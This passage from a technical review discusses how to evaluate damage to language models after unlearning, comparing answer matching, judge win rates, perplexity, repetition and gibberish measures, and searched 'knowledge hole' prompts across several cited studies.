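In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) test a simpler procedure. The model writes a free-form answer without seeing the options, and a second model, the matcher, judges whether that answer means the same as the reference. The matcher only has to recognise a paraphrase or an equivalent number, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the question.

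They first compared marking methods on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions whose answers a rule-based program can check. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of replies on which the two graders agree, $p$ and $q$ are the shares that each marks correct, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If 70% of the replies are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its $\pi$ is about −0.18. Perfect agreement gives 1. The results for replies from Qwen2.5-7B were:

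| Marking method | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the reply with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the reply with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the reply without a reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option with the highest likelihood, options not shown | 0.07 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with the program far better than a judge with 671 billion parameters that had no reference. Of the errors multiple choice made, 85% were cases where it marked the model correct but the model's written answer was wrong. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching. But the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model got right, so tests with similar accuracy can still measure different things.

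Like the legal exams' options, MMLU's options contain clues to the answers. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and it scored 39% on MMLU, compared with 25% for guessing. A model can't use these clues if the prompt leaves out the options.

MATH answers are mostly numbers and formulas, so Chandak and colleagues also tested matching on answers in ordinary language. Two of them graded four models' replies to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and to have one correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Matchers as small as Qwen3-4B agreed with a human grader almost as well as the other human did, and larger matchers agreed about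 as well as the other human. Judges without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest ones' errors were accepting wrong answers.

The rankings of 17 models changed when they were scored by matching their generated answers to a reference instead of by multiple choice. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably, while some GPT models rose. So rankings can change even among undamaged models when they have to write their answers.

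Chandak and colleagues did not test any unlearned models. But the judge that Singh and colleagues used on unlearned models is also given the reference answer, so it is a form of answer matching, and its agreement with human evaluators suggests that the method works on damaged replies. Their judge marks a reply as correct if the model refuses to answer but still reveals the key name or date. This makes sense on the forget set, where such a reply is a leak, but on a retain question it would give credit to a model that had become too ready to refuse.

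The four methods compare as follows on the Moon replies. The ROUGE-L figures are exact, and the last two columns give the verdicts that a competent grader should reach:

| Reply | Letter scoring | ROUGE-L recall | Entailment | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | Correct | 0.19 | Entailed, or neutral if strict | Match |
| Fluent wrong answer | Correct | 0.63 | Contradicted | No match |
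| Garbled reply | Correct | 0.25 | Neutral | No match |

Answer matching scores all three correctly, but it gives the wrong answer and the garbled reply the same mark. A drop in the matching score therefore means that users are getting fewer correct answers, but someone has to read the failed answers to tell whether the model has lost knowledge or the ability to write.

Converting MMLU to answer matching also means dropping questions, because many make no sense without their options, such as those that ask which of the following statements is true. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they filtered out unsuitable ones, and the remainder leaned towards science and engineering. Law, psychology and history shrank the most, so a converted test could easily miss damage in those subjects. They argue that filtering matters less for ranking models, because unsuitable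 questions act as noise. In a retain test, though, questions that neither model can answer lower both scores and make the gap between them look smaller.

They also found matching no more expensive than multiple choice, partly because models wrote longer replies when they saw the options. That comparison doesn't apply to letter scoring, where the model writes nothing, so generated answers will cost more than letter scoring for a team screening dozens of unlearning runs.

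Checking generated answers can be worth the extra effort during training as well as afterwards. In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) trained models on real and invented news, then used gradient ascent to remove the invented stories and a retain loss to preserve the real ones. GPT-4o graded the models' written answers about the real news from 1 to 10, and Lu and Koehn stopped unlearning if the grade fell by more than 20%. This prevented them from mistaking a broken model for one that had forgotten. The limit is fairly loose, since a model that started at 7 could drop to 5.6 before training stopped.

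### Arithmetic problems and checkable instructions

On some tasks, a program can score the generated answers. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school math word problems, each with a single number as its answer. The model writes out its working, and the usual scoring program extracts the final number and compares it with the reference.

GSM8K problems are much harder for a damaged model than factual questions, because a solution takes several steps, each using numbers from earlier ones. The model has to continue coherently from its own text to the end. If each token carried a 1% risk of derailing the text, about 90% of ten-token answers would stay coherent, but only 22% of 150-token solutions would.

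Fan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Qwen2.5-14B after removing WMDP knowledge:

| Test | What the model does | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | chooses an option | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA | chooses an option | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | writes a solution | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | writes a reply that follows instructions | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| WMDP entailment (lower is better) | writes a short answer | 0.28 | 0.34 |

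MathQA and GSM8K are both sets of mathematical word problems. The two models were two points apart on MathQA, where they chose the answer, and 90 points apart on GSM8K, where they had to write it. A loss of mathematical ability alone is unlikely to explain the gap, given the NPO model's MathQA score. The model could still write something, since 28% of its short replies to the hazardous questions entailed the reference. Its text most likely broke down over longer solutions, although it could also have scored zero by stopping early or never giving a final number that the program could find.

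IFEval gives a model instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length or a word that the reply must include. It requires longer and more varied text than a factual question does, but it checks only the form of the reply, not whether the content makes sense. Nonsense can therefore satisfy some instructions by accident. For example, a string of slashes obeys an instruction to avoid commas. Some of NPO's 0.14 may have been earned this way, and an evaluator could find out how much by scoring junk text. The comparison has no scores for the original Qwen model, so it is also unclear how much of the gap between RMU's 0.45 and a perfect score comes from unlearning.

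Fan and colleagues combine GSM8K and IFEval scores using the harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero. The NPO model above would get 0 on that measure, compared with 0.07 on an ordinary average. The harmonic mean is a sensible choice for measuring retained ability because a high score on one test can't compensate for collapse on another.

A retain test also has to come from a different dataset than the training data. NPO+IRM, a variant of NPO meant to resist later retraining, trains on GSM8K problems during unlearning, so a good GSM8K score for that method may partly reflect this training, even if the model has never seen the test problems.

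### Short answers and helpful demonstrations

Most of these tests require only short answers. Singh and colleagues' questions about neighbouring events, for example, needed only a word or a short phrase. The model unlearned with RMU answered 59.1% of them correctly, against 60.1% for the original model, despite its low win rate on everyday instructions. The one-point difference is well within the noise of a test with 100 distinct questions. An evaluator who ran only these questions would have concluded that RMU had not damaged the model's replies.

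A matcher or an inference model may also miss faults in the rest of the reply. If a reply names the right volcano and then repeats the name until it reaches the token limit, both may mark it as correct. GSM8K tests more of the reply because the final number comes last, but it covers only one kind of writing, and a model could solve arithmetic problems while failing at letters, summaries or explanations.

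The two sample answers that Fan and colleagues put before each question may also hide damage. They are useful on the forget set, where a formatting failure could pass for forgetting. But on retain questions, a model that can't begin an answer properly by itself may copy the pattern of the examples, and the evaluator would then miss the fault.

How much solved examples help an unlearned model depends on the test. Singh and colleagues put three solved retain questions in front of their forget questions. In one set of runs, RMU correctly answered five of the 100 questions that it had failed under every rewording, but only with the solved examples. The original model also gained five, so the examples helped both equally. Doshi and Stickland found far larger gains from solved examples on some unlearning benchmarks. Neither experiment measured retained knowledge. For that, the most direct check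 is to run the same questions with and without solved examples on both models. If the unlearned model gains much more from the examples than the original does, unlearning has probably damaged the way it answers.

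## Judged quality and automatic detection of broken text

A request to write a thank-you letter or plan a week of dinners has many good answers, so there is no reference reply to compare against. Evaluators usually give the unlearned model open-ended prompts like these and have a model judge assess the replies. Judging takes time and money, so they also use cheaper measures that detect only broken text.

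### Comparing replies with the original model's

Singh and colleagues took their prompts from AlpacaEval and showed the judge two replies to each, one from the unlearned model and one from the original. The judge scored both from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the reply with the higher score won. The win rate combines the number of wins $W$, losses $L$ and ties $T$:

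$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + 0.5\,T}{W + L + T}$$

If an unlearned model wins on 60 of 300 prompts, ties on 90 and loses on 150, its win rate is $(60 + 45)/300 = 0.35$.

The unlearned model should be compared with the original model so that the win rate measures only what unlearning changed. A chat model with three billion parameters gives poor replies to some prompts even before unlearning, and a comparison with a stronger model would count those as damage. A model that writes as it did before unlearning should win about as often as it loses, for a win rate of 0.5. Singh and colleagues treat 0.5 as the target because they don't expect unlearning to improve a model. A win rate of 0.7 would mean that unlearning had changed the model's ordinary replies, even if the judge preferred the new ones.

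A model can have a win rate of 0.5 even if the quality of its text changed. It scores 0.5 if it ties on all 300 prompts, but also if it does better on 150 and worse on the other 150. The 0.35 in the example could also come from 210 ties, 90 losses and no wins. Reporting the numbers of wins, ties and losses next to the win rate would distinguish these cases.

The win rate also measures how often replies lose but not by how much. A model whose replies are all slightly worse than the original's has a win rate of zero, the same as a model that writes only punctuation marks.

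The prompts limit what the win rate can detect. Singh and colleagues left tests of reasoning and truthfulness out of their main results because they think the judge's comparison already covers both. Their RWKU results cast doubt on this, since GradDiff kept a win rate of 0.42 after losing most of its reasoning score. Everyday instructions rarely need several steps of reasoning, so a model can lose much of that ability without losing many comparisons.

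### Grades on a fixed scale

In MT-Bench, the judge grades each reply on its own from 1 to 10, and the score is the average grade. This average shows the size of the damage. In the WMDP experiments, RMU barely lowered the score, while SCRUB brought it close to the minimum. MT-Bench also asks follow-up questions, so the model has to build on its own earlier reply, which AlpacaEval's single prompts don't require.

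Absolute grading also needs the original model, because a grade of 7 means little without the original model's grade from the same judge. The judge in the AlpacaEval comparisons already scores each reply from 1 to 10, so an evaluator could report the average scores as well as the win rate without extra calls to the judge.

Liao and colleagues asked the judge to grade readability, specificity and logic separately. In principle, separate grades can show what kind of damage a model has. A garbled reply should score low on all three, while a fluent reply that doesn't answer the question should be readable but unspecific. In their results on MMLU questions, however, all three grades put the models in the same order. Either the damage affected all three qualities together, or the judge gave all three grades based on overall quality. An evaluator could test this by having the judge grade fluent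 answers to the wrong question and correct answers with scrambled words.

### Faults of model judges

A judge may prefer a reply because of its position in the prompt. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, measured this by asking their judge about every pair twice, with the order of the replies swapped. In a run with 100 prompts, the second reply won 21.5% of the comparisons, the first won 16.5%, and 62% were ties. After they excluded the prompts on which the judge declared a tie in both orders, its two verdicts conflicted 55.3% of the time, so most of the verdicts that could have moved the win rate depended on the order.

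Peleg and colleagues responded by counting a win only if the judge preferred the same reply in both orders. This removes the position effect but probably pulls win rates towards 0.5. Suppose the judge prefers the original model's reply in one order and calls a tie in the other. Averaging the two verdicts would give the unlearned model 0.25 for that prompt, while the strict rule would give it 0.5 if conflicts count as ties. Win rates under the two rules are therefore not directly comparable.

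Judges may also favour long or detailed replies. Singh and colleagues' prompt includes level of detail among its four criteria, which gives longer replies an advantage. Unlearned models may lose out because retain training on short factual answers can teach them to reply briefly. A short reply may disappoint a user who wanted an explanation, but it isn't broken. Evaluators can check for this effect by reporting the average length of each model's replies and recalculating the win rate on pairs of similar length. Style may also affect ratings, and could explain why the judge in Liao and colleagues' experiment rated the RMU model's answers above the original model's.

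To check the judge against people, Peleg and colleagues showed 14 participants pairs of replies without telling them which model had written which. The judge gave the unlearned models an average win rate of 47.3%, and the participants gave them 44.1%. The averages are close, but the judge's errors differed by method, which can change which method looks better. The judge rated JensUn++, the method that Peleg and colleagues propose, lower than the participants did, and it rated PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, higher.

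The participants also often disagreed with each other. Three people rated most pairs, and all three agreed on only 54.1% of those. Human ratings can therefore show whether a judge is biased overall, but they can't determine which of two closely matched methods is better.

The choice of judge may also affect the score. Singh and colleagues used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which its provider could change or withdraw, while Peleg and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. JensUn's win rate on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 0.48 in Singh and colleagues' paper and 0.38 after four successive removals in Peleg and colleagues' paper. The papers also differ in their forget topics, training data and treatment of ties, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the judge. Scoring one set of replies with several judges, as Fan and colleagues did for entailment, would show the judge's effect.

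Judges sometimes fail to return a usable verdict, and Peleg and colleagues discarded about 1.5% of their comparisons for this reason. If garbled replies cause these failures more often than normal replies do, discarding the comparisons makes a broken model look slightly better.

One control would reveal several of these faults. If an evaluator samples two replies to each prompt from the original model and has the judge compare them, the win rate should be close to 0.5. Repeating this a few times shows how far the win rate moves by chance.

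All these checks add to the cost. Peleg and colleagues tried 39 combinations of method and learning rate on one small model. Judging 100 prompts in both orders for each combination would take 7,800 judgements. Evaluating each trained model took about 45 minutes, half as long as training it. Because of the cost, Singh and colleagues used only 100 prompts outside their main results, and the standard error with that few can be as high as 0.05. A team could save money by using cheaper measures to reject obviously broken models before paying for a judge.

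### Perplexity on retained text

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Dividing the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before gives a ratio, where 1 means no change. A ratio of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens has halved.

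In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured this ratio on Wikipedia passages. They sorted the passages into ten subject areas, built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set in a separate run. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages from the same subject and 2.4-fold on passages from unrelated subjects. A small share of passages showed little or no increase.

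They then tested whether the higher perplexity came with a loss of knowledge. From the passages they made multiple-choice questions, which they put to the models without showing the text:

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Accuracy fell most where perplexity rose most, but the two measures indicated different amounts of damage. On unrelated subjects, the model gave correct tokens less than half their old probability, yet its accuracy on the questions fell only about three points.

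Perplexity may exaggerate the loss of knowledge, since a model can assign lower probability to an author's wording without losing any facts. But the questions were multiple choice, so they may also have missed damage that written answers would have revealed. Su and colleagues ran this check on only one model and one unlearning method, and they caution against treating it as a general validation of perplexity.

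Perplexity, like the log-probabilities in whole-answer scoring, detects a dominant junk token but does not detect a model that fails only when it continues its own text. Average perplexity can also hide a few badly damaged passages. Su and colleagues found very large increases in perplexity on many passages under gradient ascent, so evaluators should report the worst few per cent as well as the mean.

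Evaluators could instead have the original model calculate the perplexity of text that the unlearned model wrote. That would test generation, but a reply that keeps repeating a phrase might score better than a good one, because the phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times.

### Measuring repetition

The variety score in the results of Singh and colleagues is a weighted average of two entropies, one for two-word sequences and one for three-word sequences. For sequences of $n$ words,

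$$H_n = -\sum_{s} f(s)\,\log_2 f(s)$$

where $f(s)$ is the share of the reply's $n$-word sequences that are the sequence $s$. If every sequence occurs once, the entropy is as high as it can be for a reply of that length.

The three replies to the Moon question from the previous section show what $H_2$ measures. The garbled reply, "the of the of the of the of the of", has only two different two-word sequences and scores 0.99. The correct paraphrase has twelve two-word sequences, all different, and scores 3.58. The fluent wrong answer has thirteen, also all different, and scores 3.70. Fourteen different words in random order would also score 3.70.

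The measure therefore detects loops and little else, as results from Singh and colleagues (SimNPO and DPO) and Peleg and colleagues (the rest) show. Arrows run from the original model to the unlearned one:

| Method and model | MMLU (%) | Variety score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.6 → 57.7 | 637 → 101 | 0.10 |
| PDU, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 → 78.8 | 808 → 262 | 0.04 |
| GradDiff, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 → 79.6 | 808 → 771 | 0.35 |
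| DPO, Phi-3 Mini (RWKU) | 63.4 → 61.9 | 708 → 722 | 0.20 |
| RMU, Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 → 23.5 | 752 → 566 | 0.04 |

The variety score shows damage in the SimNPO and PDU models, while their MMLU scores barely drop. PDU's one-point drop on MMLU is about the size of the standard error on the 2,000 questions that Peleg and colleagues used. The PDU model came from a search over learning rates and had forgotten all the targeted facts, so a team that chose its settings by MMLU and forgetting alone could have picked it. Peleg and colleagues aimed for models with a win rate of at least 0.4, which rules it out.

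DPO's replies were usually judged worse than the original model's, but DPO passes the repetition test because the variety score doesn't detect wrong or evasive answers when the wording is varied.

The RMU result comes from the highest learning rate in the search. The model kept three quarters of the original variety score but lost nearly every comparison. PDU on the same Llama model, at one of its higher learning rates, had a much lower variety score of 362 but a win rate of 0.215. The variety score can therefore rank two damaged models in the wrong order. MMLU was a better warning for the RMU model, whose accuracy on it had fallen below chance.

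Variety scores also depend on reply length. A 15-word reply has 14 two-word sequences, so its $H_2$ can't exceed 3.8, while a 200-word reply can reach 7.6. The original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scores 637 in one paper and 752 in the other. Peleg and colleagues allowed replies of up to 1,000 tokens, which may explain part of the difference. Scores from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the prompts and length limits match.

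### Gibberish classifiers and judges

A more direct approach checks whether a reply makes sense as language. In *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) scored replies with an automatic gibberish measure, on which higher scores are better. They worked with LLaVA-7B, which answers questions about images, and removed what it knew about a set of invented people. One of their baselines, IdkPO, trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know".

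IdkPO scored 91.7 out of 100 on the gibberish measure for questions about people the model should still have known, higher than gradient ascent (81.3) and NPO (89.9). But its word overlap with the reference answers was 5.7%, compared with 49.7% before unlearning and 20.6% for gradient ascent. Word overlap is a crude measure, but a drop this large suggests that the model had stopped answering most of the questions. A gibberish detector should still score "I don't know" highly because it is good English.

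Peleg and colleagues instead used a model judge to label each reply as gibberish or not. They put the same question to people, defining gibberish as text that is impossible to follow as language, so readable replies passed even if they were wrong or refused to answer. The judge and the participants disagreed on only 4 of 278 replies. The participants were far more consistent here than when they chose between two replies, and were unanimous on 95.9% of the replies that only some of them rated.

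The judge worked on questions about the removed topics. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after Peleg and colleagues had removed four topics one after another:

| Method | Gibberish on removed topics (%) | MMLU (%) | Win rate on everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 58.0 | 0.500 |
| GradDiff | 84.1 | 57.2 | 0.474 |
| PDU | 79.6 | 58.5 | 0.475 |
| JensUn | 77.2 | 58.9 | 0.381 |
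| NPO | 25.3 | 58.2 | 0.375 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 57.8 | 0.485 |

GradDiff answered most questions about the removed topics with gibberish, yet nearly matched the original model on everyday prompts. NPO wrote much less gibberish on the removed topics but had the lowest win rate. Both measures are needed because a model can write poorly on one kind of prompt and normally on another. Neither fault is visible in the MMLU scores.

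JensUn's 77.2% is surprising because JensUn trains the model to say "No idea". To make the training target, JensUn repeats that phrase and cuts it to the length of the old answer, so the model may never learn to finish a refusal. In one example from Peleg and colleagues, the reply began with "No" and then talked repeatedly about the lead singer of the band No Doubt. JensUn++, which trains the model on a complete refusal sentence, produced no gibberish.

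A yes/no verdict doesn't distinguish awkward text from good text. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) score text 0 if it is unreadable, 1 if it is understandable but unnatural, and 2 if it is fluent. A model judge grades only fluency and ignores correctness and helpfulness. The researchers tested models that read images of documents, and made them unlearn invented people's medical reports and employment contracts over 100 successive requests.

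The scale detected the damage done by MANU, a method that removes neurons. MANU's score on retained people fell from 0.77 after 50 requests to 0.45 after 100. KL-Min, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, scored 0.37 on the people it had to forget and 1.84 on those it had to keep, so its text had broken down mainly for the first group.

MMUnlearner, another method built for image models, did well on fluency, scoring 1.83 on retained people after 100 requests. The fluency score did not reflect a drop in accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the retained people's documents. Accuracy fell from the original model's 88.1% to 42.7% on Qwen2-VL-7B and from 67.2% to 57.3% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two models that Wang and colleagues tested.

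Averages on this scale can also be ambiguous. An average of 0.9 might mean that almost every reply is understandable but awkward, or that nearly half are fluent and the rest unreadable. Publishing the share of replies that scored zero would distinguish the two cases.

### Decoding and reply length

All these measures except perplexity on fixed text depend on how the model's tokens are picked. Liao and colleagues used greedy decoding for their examples of failed replies, to avoid the ambiguity and rare tokens that random sampling introduces. Greedy decoding makes a result repeatable and shows the model's most probable token at each step. It also makes loops more visible, because once repetition is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding can't leave the loop, whereas sampling may pick another token and end it.

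Greedy decoding can also hide damage. Suppose that unlearning gives junk tokens a total probability of 0.5% at every position. Greedy decoding would never pick one, because some other token is always more likely. A model that samples from its full distribution would put at least one junk token into 63% of its 200-token replies. Many deployed models sample, so their users would see damage that an evaluator using greedy decoding would miss. Running both methods on the original and the unlearned model would catch damage that appears under only one of them. The original model's results would show how many loops and stray tokens are normal.

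The limit on reply length matters as much. Peleg and colleagues stopped replies to factual questions at 50 tokens, since the correct answers were a few words long, but allowed up to 1,000 tokens on the AlpacaEval prompts for the variety score. In the earlier model of accumulating errors, a 0.1% risk of error per token leaves 95% of replies intact after 50 tokens but only 37% after 1,000. The gibberish rates above come from replies with the 50-token limit, so they can't show how often longer replies break down. A short limit also hides a model's inability to stop, because the evaluator cuts off its replies.

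## Prompts near the removed topic and prompts found by search

The scoring method and the choice of prompts are separate decisions. A model judge will miss broken text if none of the prompts trigger it, and letter scoring can reveal damage if the questions are well chosen. On TruthfulQA, the RMU model's written answers scored almost the same as the original model's, but its letter-scored accuracy collapsed on MMLU questions that followed a question about the removed topic.

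### Harmless questions in a sensitive context

Ling and colleagues put a solved WMDP question in front of each MMLU question and scored only the answer to the MMLU question. On plain MMLU, Zephyr-7B scored 58.1% before unlearning and 56.4% after RMU. With the WMDP question in front, the original model scored 55.9% and the RMU model 29.4%, not far above guessing. The added question lowered the original model's score by only 2.2 points, so most of the RMU model's drop comes from unlearning. The score after RA² also fell sharply, from 56.6% to 43.0%.

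These are *near-forget prompts*, harmless prompts whose wording or context is close to the removed topic. Few users would ask about pathogens and then about algebra, so 29.4% doesn't estimate accuracy in ordinary use. The damage was smaller when Ling and colleagues put only the label "biosecurity risk" in front of harmless questions. The RMU model then got 50.2% right and the original model 53.1%.

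Written answers can also fail on such prompts. Ling and colleagues repeated their question about the green pigment in plants, which the RMU model had answered correctly, with an added note that the question appeared in a biosecurity risk review and that it needed no operational instructions. The RMU model now wrote "This is a s" followed by a run of the letter "a", while the RA² model still answered correctly. The note contained nothing hazardous, and a user working in public health could easily write something similar.

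Clean MMLU accuracy barely reflects this damage. Ling and colleagues trained twelve versions of their method that differed only in the direction they pushed the activations for removed text. Accuracy on clean MMLU stayed between 56.7% and 57.3%, while accuracy after a WMDP question ranged from 23.5% to 44.6%. All these scores come from multiple choice, so the difference is due entirely to the prompts.

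Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark, instead replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term common in the removed texts. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, but scores for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB hardly changed, and some rose slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods had made the planted terms so improbable that the models easily rejected them. A stable score on this test can therefore result from suppressing a few words. The planted option may also make questions easier for an undamaged model, since the original Zephyr-7B scored three points higher on Ling and colleagues' perturbed MMLU than on plain MMLU.

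### Searching for knowledge holes

Near-forget versions of MMLU still use questions that somebody wrote for an exam. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated new questions and looked for the ones that an unlearned model could no longer answer. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

- It is a valid, well-formed question.
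- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set doesn't contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition excludes questions that the developer meant the model to fail.

Ko and colleagues started with *adjacent prompts*. A language model picked keywords from each forget-set sample and wrote a harmless question about each one. In one example, a text about making a pipe bomb led to a question about how people use pipes in plumbing. This step didn't use the unlearned models, so the researchers could ask several of them the same questions.

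They then trained a second language model, Llama-2-7B, to write prompts that make a particular unlearned model fail. This prompt writer started from the adjacent prompts and from questions based on the retain set. It rewrote them, sent each new prompt $q$ to the unlearned model, and received a reward that depended on the reply $r$. A model judge set the main part of the reward:

$$J(q,r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question} \\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish} \\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

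Here $c(q,r)$ lies between 0 and 9 and is higher for worse replies. Without the zero for invalid questions, the writer could earn a high reward by sending nonsense. Maximising $J$ alone would still encourage it to repeat one successful prompt forever, so the full objective adds other terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(q,r) + \lambda_{1} N_{\text{words}}(q) + \lambda_{2} N_{\text{meaning}}(q)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_{3} H(\pi)$$

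The two $N$ terms reward variety in wording and meaning. The KL term penalises the writer $\pi$ for drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the entropy term $H$ encourages it to keep exploring. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$, $\lambda_3$ and $\beta$ balance these terms. Throughout training, Ko and colleagues kept every prompt that earned the full judge reward of 10.

GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any question that a forget-set text could help answer. This cut RMU's searched prompts from 1,627 to 359, because RMU's forget set consists of biology papers full of harmless information. Most prompts for the other methods remained. Finally, Ko and colleagues removed near-duplicates and chose subsets about as varied as the adjacent prompts, which left 75 searched prompts for RMU and 300 to 350 for each of the other methods.

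Ko and colleagues did not filter prompts for the second condition, that the original model answers well. They checked it afterwards by grading the original model's replies from 1 to 10. The grades averaged 7.7 on the prompts found for RMU but about 6 on those found for the other methods, so some of the prompts probably don't meet the strict definition of a hole.

### What the failure rates measure

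Ko and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, using the model Li and colleagues had released, and tested three other methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, and NPOGD combines NPO with an ordinary retain loss. LLMU uses gradient ascent and a retain loss, and also trains the model to give irrelevant replies to harmful requests. Ko and colleagues used these three methods to remove 50 harmful samples, on subjects such as weapons and drugs, and trained with each method until the model gave no harmful replies to those samples.

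The last two columns show the share of prompts on which the unlearned model's reply got the lowest grade, 1, which usually means an incomplete or gibberish reply:

| Method | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Adjacent prompts (%) | Searched prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| GAKL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 75.2 | 89.4 |
| NPOGD | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 31.7 | 82.3 |
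| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 45.7 | 98.7 |

The original models never got the lowest grade on an adjacent prompt and got it on at most 1% of the prompts found by search. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.3 points after unlearning. MT-Bench scores showed some sign of the damage for LLMU and GAKL but little for RMU.

The 98.7% means that RMU failed on 74 of 75 prompts that Ko and colleagues had kept because the model had already failed on them. It mainly shows that the failures recur when the model answers again, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. It also can't be used to rank the methods, since each method has its own searched prompts.

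Low grades on prompts found by search are weak evidence of overall damage. After 400 training steps, a partly trained LLMU model still gave harmful replies to 54% of the forget-set requests and answered adjacent prompts almost normally, with an average grade of 7.2. But the search found prompts on which its average grade was 1.7. Running the same search against the original model would show how many such failures exist without any unlearning.

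The adjacent prompts give a closer estimate of the real failure rate because Ko and colleagues chose them without looking at the unlearned models' replies. But these prompts cover only questions built from forget-set keywords. The 161 prompts for the three gradient-based methods and 105 for RMU are enough to show that between a third and three quarters of the replies were useless.

Much of LLMU's damage on these prompts came at the end of training. At step 600, the model still gave harmful replies to two of the 50 requests (4%), and its average grade on adjacent prompts was 7.0. By step 740 it gave none, but the grade had fallen to 3.4. A developer who insists on removing the last few harmful replies may therefore end up with much worse answers to adjacent prompts.

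The damage also varies between training runs. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time updating all the model's weights instead of a small add-on. The average grade on adjacent prompts fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The MT-Bench score barely changed, from 6.70 to 6.62. Three judges gave similar results, so the grades here probably depend less on the judge than on the training run.

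The search is good at finding failures that an evaluator wouldn't think to test. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here". The LLMU model answered a question about losing weight with a fluent remark about the smell of freedom and sugarcane in Cuba, which a test for repetition would not detect.

The prompts found by search also give some idea of how far the damage reaches. For the three gradient-based methods, they cover everyday subjects such as food, history, law and folklore. Some of this variety may come from the starting prompts, which included TruthfulQA questions on similar subjects. But these methods also used TruthfulQA as the retain set, so the models were failing on the kind of question that training should have protected. For RMU, the prompts cluster around viruses and vaccines, even though the search also started from questions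 about Wikipedia articles. This fits the earlier account that RMU disturbs activations mainly on text that resembles the forget set.

### Repairing the holes

An obvious remedy is to train the model on the prompts it fails. Ko and colleagues first tried this after unlearning, using the LLMU model and two kinds of training. Ordinary training on good answers eliminated the lowest grades on adjacent prompts, but the model again gave harmful replies to 10% of the forget-set requests. Training it to match the original model's predictions undid most of the unlearning, and it gave harmful replies to 90% of those requests. A new search still found failures in both repaired models. The model with ordinary training got the lowest grade on 65.5% of the new prompts, and the other model got it on 15.0%.

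They also tried protecting the prompts during unlearning. They built a new retain set from 600 searched prompts, 100 adjacent prompts and 117 TruthfulQA questions, ran LLMU again, searched for new failures, and repeated the cycle. No model gave harmful replies to the forget-set requests, but the holes remained:

| Round | Lowest grade on adjacent prompts (%) | Lowest grade on newly searched prompts (%) |
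|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 87.1 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 94.9 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 91.7 |

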